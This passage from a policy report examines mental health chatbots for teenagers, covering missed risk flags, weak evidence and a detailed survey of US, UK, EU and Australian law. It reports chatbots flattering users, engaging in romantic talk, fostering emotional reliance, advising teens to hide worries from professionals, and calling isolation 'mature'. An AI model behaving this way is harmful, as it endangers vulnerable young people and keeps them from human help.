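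Staff can miss a young person in danger if the software doesn't flag the risk. Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a busy counsellor looking at the dashboard might have skipped it. Alongside also struggled to spot eating disorders, though the company told Prothero that it has since improved how it handles them. At Sonar, a coach who follows 20 chats at once may start approving suggested replies without thinking about them.

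A chatbot can escalate a case quickly without treating the pupil effectively. In the largest study of Alongside, distress fell in the short term but the improvement had gone by three months, and there was little or no effect on depression, anxiety or loneliness. The service may still be valuable if it alerts an adult to a pupil in danger, but that pupil then needs treatment from someone else.

### When no human care is available

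Schools with the fewest staff have the most reason to buy such a service but are the least able to respond to its alerts. YPulse, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that 17% of American high schools have no counsellor. An administrator with no mental health training may respond to an alert by just calling the parent or the police. Sonar partly solves this by employing its own coaches, who can handle the first hour but can't provide months of therapy.

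A chatbot should promise a response only when someone is available to give it. If staff work only on weekdays, the chatbot should say so before a pupil confides in it on a Saturday night, and give an emergency number that works at that hour. An alert that goes unread until Monday may be worse than no alert, because the pupil may wait for a call instead of waking a parent.

Outside rich countries there may be no helpline in the teenager's language and no psychiatrist within a day's travel. The chatbot can then help the teenager think of an adult who has been kind before, perhaps an aunt or a teacher, and work out what to say. It can encourage them to stay near other people and away from anything they might use to hurt themselves. The next day it can ask whether they spoke to anyone, and suggest someone else if they didn't. Current models can do all of this, but they are no substitute for a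 person who can see that the teenager is safe.

Trained non-specialists could provide some of that contact at lower cost. In WHO's programme in Jordan, they have supported chatbot users by phone, though so far only young adults. Even that takes stable funding, and consumer apps have not always lasted. During the 2026 assessment, the mental health apps Earkick and Youper, which together had reported more than 3 million users, disappeared from app stores without warning or referrals to other care.

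## What do laws, companies and professional bodies require?

Most chatbots that young people confide in fall outside the two sets of rules that protect patients. Medical device rules cover products whose makers intend them to diagnose or treat illness, and licensing rules cover people who practise as doctors or therapists. Usually neither applies to ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers it for general use and no person is treating the user. Since 2025, lawmakers have started to write rules for chatbots themselves, mostly to protect minors.

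### Where medical device rules begin

In the United States, the FDA looks mainly at what a company says its product is for. Under a 2016 law, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease is not a medical device. A company that advertises an app as a treatment for depression needs the FDA's authorisation, while one that sells the same app for everyday stress usually doesn't. The agency also chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk apps for people with a diagnosis, such as one that offers a daily coping technique.

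Companies can avoid some requirements by promising less. Woebot's founder blamed the app's closure on the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements, but ChatGPT, which teenagers use for the same problems, never had to meet them.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, and none was a generative product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026). The agency has cleared narrower prescription software, such as Motivista for some symptoms of schizophrenia, but this software does not hold conversations.

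On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. Moen, whose company sells a wellbeing app, overlooks this paper and also writes that the FDA did nothing in public after its advisers discussed generative mental health devices in November 2025. In the paper, the FDA asks how to assess risk, what companies should prove before selling a device and how to monitor products afterwards. It proposes to judge a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that treats a depressed teenager on its own would presumably rank high on both.

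The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports that approach but wants the FDA to leave out software that does not legally count as a device, which would exclude most general-purpose chatbots. The paper itself is not binding. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, clinicians and manufacturers sent hundreds of comments.

Under 2025 guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), digital mental health software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does more than simple tasks such as showing information or storing a mood diary. A chatbot that offers tailored CBT for depression would normally qualify. Limbic, a chatbot that some NHS talking therapy services use to take referrals, is certified in a device class that requires an independent check. ChatGPT has had no such check because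 its maker does not give it a medical purpose.

### Laws against AI therapy

Illinois has one of the strictest laws, which since August 2025 has forbidden anyone to offer or advertise therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The law applies to clients of every age and exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

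Nevada forbids companies to claim that an AI system can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies do with users' data. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is behind them, which should make it harder to offer a character called "Licensed CBT Therapist".

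These laws also depend heavily on what a company claims. A 15-year-old in Illinois can still tell ChatGPT about weeks of low mood, because OpenAI does not offer it as therapy. The maker of Ash, an app built for mental health support, withdrew it from the state. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash saw a complaint that the law had banned apps like it but left unregulated chatbots alone. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the law does have this weakness.

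### Duties on companion chatbots

California and New York regulate how chatbots behave, whether or not their makers call them therapy. The table compares their laws with the other main ones.

| Law | Whom it protects | Main requirement | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Clients of any age | A licensed professional must conduct therapy | August 2025 |
| New York's first companion law | Users of any age | A plan for suicidal users, and reminders that the companion is not human | November 2025 |
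| California SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and a suicide protocol | January 2026 |
| Australian industry codes | Under-18s | Keep sexual, self-harm and suicide content from children | March 2026 |
| EU AI Act, disclosure rule | Users of any age | Tell people they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| New York S9051B | Minors and users of unknown age | No features from 12 unsafe categories | January 2027 |
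| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Under-18s | Time limits, parental controls and limits on health treatment | Mostly July 2027 |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine and that OpenAI, which his parents are suing, supported it. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors, which included a break reminder every three hours.

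Under Adam's Law, a company must either work out each user's age or give everyone the child protections. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system, while websites may have to estimate age from a face or check an identity document. Under the state's draft rules for websites, typing in a date of birth will not be enough. The two lawyers expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

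From July 2027, chatbots will by default end a child's session after one hour and limit the child to two hours a day across one company's products. They will also send no push notifications and will not use earlier conversations in new ones. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). A teenager who won't link a parent will therefore keep the default limits, but could open another company's chatbot after two hours.

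Under the memory rule, a chatbot that forgets each conversation is less likely to become a teenager's closest friend, but it may also miss warning signs spread over several days. The law exempts information necessary for the child's safety, so companies could still keep a record of those signs. The time limit has no explicit exception for a teenager who is in crisis when the hour ends.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child's physical or mental health. The only exception is for chatbots that are designed for that purpose, regulated by the FDA as medical devices and covered by federal health privacy law. No generative mental health chatbot had FDA authorisation in September 2026, so few if any can currently use the exception.

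A chatbot could still explain what depression is, but it is less clear what it could tell a girl whose period is two weeks late. Telling her to take a pregnancy test sounds like information, while telling her that she is probably pregnant sounds more like a diagnosis. Nervous companies may avoid both. The law expressly protects only one kind of health and safety information, which covers abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances.

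Companies must also try to prevent several kinds of failure that researchers have found in tests: excessive flattery, romantic talk, encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and advice to hide worries from a professional or suitable adult.

If a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the law lets a company either alert a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line, although Lecher reported that companies will have to alert parents. The company must tell the child about any alert, and it should not send one that risks serious harm to the child. This exception would protect a girl with a violent father, provided that the company understood what she had written. A separate clause requires companies to notify a parent where practicable if they learn that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of a chatbot, but it does not include the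 exception for alerts that risk serious harm.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue. Independent auditors must check companies by 2029, but those with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers many small makers of companion apps, whose products did worst when paediatricians tested them.

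New York's new law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is broader. It covers almost any generative chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A customer service bot is exempt only if it can't answer questions on other subjects, so ChatGPT is very likely covered, though Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any specific product.

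New York's youth AI chatbot safety law bars features including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and lewd conversation (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that does not need government ID, and delete the age data afterwards. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Companies had only about two months to prepare.

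### Federal and international rules

In June 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. It left out a duty of care (a general obligation on companies to prevent harm), which some senators consider essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). That August, a Senate committee approved four proposals of its own, some of them on chatbots, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports. The House and Senate do not appear to have agreed on a final text by early December.

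The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has investigated companion chatbots but has not yet set rules for them. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The Commission appears to have published no findings from the orders by early December 2026.

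In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible risks from AI, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation is probably more than a follow-up to the FTC's 2025 orders, because Anthropic did not receive one and does not allow under-18s to use its chatbot.

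In the UK, the Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users share content with one another, so it may not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. In June 2026 the government announced a ban on social media for under-16s, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* that it would also restrict chatbots.

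On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on extending the online safety law to more chatbots. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) describes the aim as protecting people from illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England, so an extended law might cover a chatbot that encouraged it. The law would probably not cover a chatbot that told a depressed girl it was "mature" to spend a month alone in her room, because that advice is harmful but legal.

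The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bans systems that cause serious harm by exploiting a person's age. The disclosure rule does little for a teenager who already knows they are talking to software. The European Parliament backed a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, unless parents agree, in a non-binding vote in November 2025.

Australia's industry codes require companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual material and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The online safety regulator, eSafety, can enforce the codes with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s does not cover standalone chatbots.

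### Companies' own age limits

Character.AI went furthest, ending open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s. It announced the change in October 2025, limited them to two hours of chat a day in the meantime, and ended the chats by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos and interactive stories. The company also began estimating users' ages with its own software, and adults mistaken for minors could verify their age through an outside firm.

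The ban did not delete teenagers' earlier chats. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that Character.AI is in bankruptcy and that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the app and users' chat histories. The bid depends on transferring those histories without asking users for permission again.

Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in early 2026 but kept its general assistant open to them. OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT with different settings. In January 2026 it began predicting ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as how old the account is and when the user is active. Users whose age it can't predict confidently get the teen version, and adults can prove their age with a selfie.

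Age checks misclassify both minors and adults. ChatGPT left testers who said they were 13 in the adult version, while some adults will have to submit a photo of their face to discuss depression without restrictions. The photo requirement may put off people who use chatbots for their anonymity.

### What professional bodies and charities advise

The American Psychological Association, the largest professional body for US psychologists, issued a health advisory on generative chatbots and wellness apps in November 2025. It advises people not to use them as a substitute for a qualified professional and asks companies to provide special safeguards for children and teenagers. It also asks lawmakers to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. It sees a possible role for AI in mental health care, but wants clinical trials and long-term studies first.

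In 2025 NHS England's mental health director, Claire Murdoch, also warned young people not to rely on general-purpose chatbots for therapy. But the government's ten-year NHS plan, published that year, foresees AI-driven virtual therapists for people with mild or moderate needs. The two positions are compatible if the NHS tests the products and staff remain responsible for patients. England's health guidance body, NICE, took that approach in 2023, when it recommended several digital CBT programmes for children with mild to moderate anxiety or low mood, on condition that a professional supports their use and researchers collect more evidence.

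Charities are mostly wary of AI companions but disagree about chatbots in general. The Jed Foundation wants companies to stop offering AI companions to minors, but accepts that other AI tools could help young people reach care. Jon Yates, who runs the Youth Endowment Fund, said the most vulnerable children need "a human not a bot". The Centre for Young Lives is more hopeful that chatbots could help children reach support.

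### Should minors be kept away?

People who favour restriction argue that nobody would let an untested drug or an unlicensed adult treat depressed children. No randomised trial of a generative mental health chatbot in under-18s appears to exist, and companion chatbots have repeatedly failed tests with simulated teenagers. A teenager in distress can't easily tell good advice from flattery. Supporters of restriction also argue that a ban makes the company responsible for protecting children, whereas parental controls rely on parents, many of whom don't know their child confides in a chatbot.

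Opponents argue that bans can harm young people more than they protect them. Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from a technology policy think tank. Ambrose argues that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, arguing that it would impose one model of parenting on every family (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*).

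The strongest argument against bans is that some young people have nobody but a chatbot to confide in. Parental controls suit a teenager with kind, attentive parents, but they work badly for one who has already asked a parent for help and not received it.

Much therefore depends on what young people do when a chatbot turns them away. Some may talk to a friend or call a helpline, some may move to a worse product, and some may tell no one. No published study appears to have followed teenagers after Character.AI closed its chats to them, so the evidence comes from other restrictions.

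Many people get round broad blocks. When Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing censorship rose. When the UK began enforcing age checks on pornography in July 2025, apps that disguise a user's location rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Neither case shows what a depressed 15-year-old would do, but switching to another chatbot is easier than either workaround.

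Withdrawing a chatbot can also hurt people who are attached to it. After the companion app Replika removed sexual role-play in 2023, researchers led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard Business School found that users mourned their companions as if they had lost someone. Those users were adults and the change concerned sex, but some teenagers in the Woebot trial also missed their chatbot afterwards. Character.AI gave its teenage users less than a month's notice.

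Rules that stop chatbots from declaring love, flattering users or claiming fake credentials take little or no useful help away from minors. A rule that stopped general-purpose chatbots from discussing low mood or contraception would take away more, especially from those who can't ask about these things at home. Illinois restricted products marketed as therapy, which may have left some teenagers with tools that weren't designed for therapy. California's approach seems better on this point because it governs what general-purpose chatbots do, though its ban on treatment could still make companies too cautious.

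Better evidence may come from California. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how often they referred users to crisis services, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Time limits for minors begin the same month. Researchers would still have to ask teenagers where they went when their hour was up, because referral counts won't show this.
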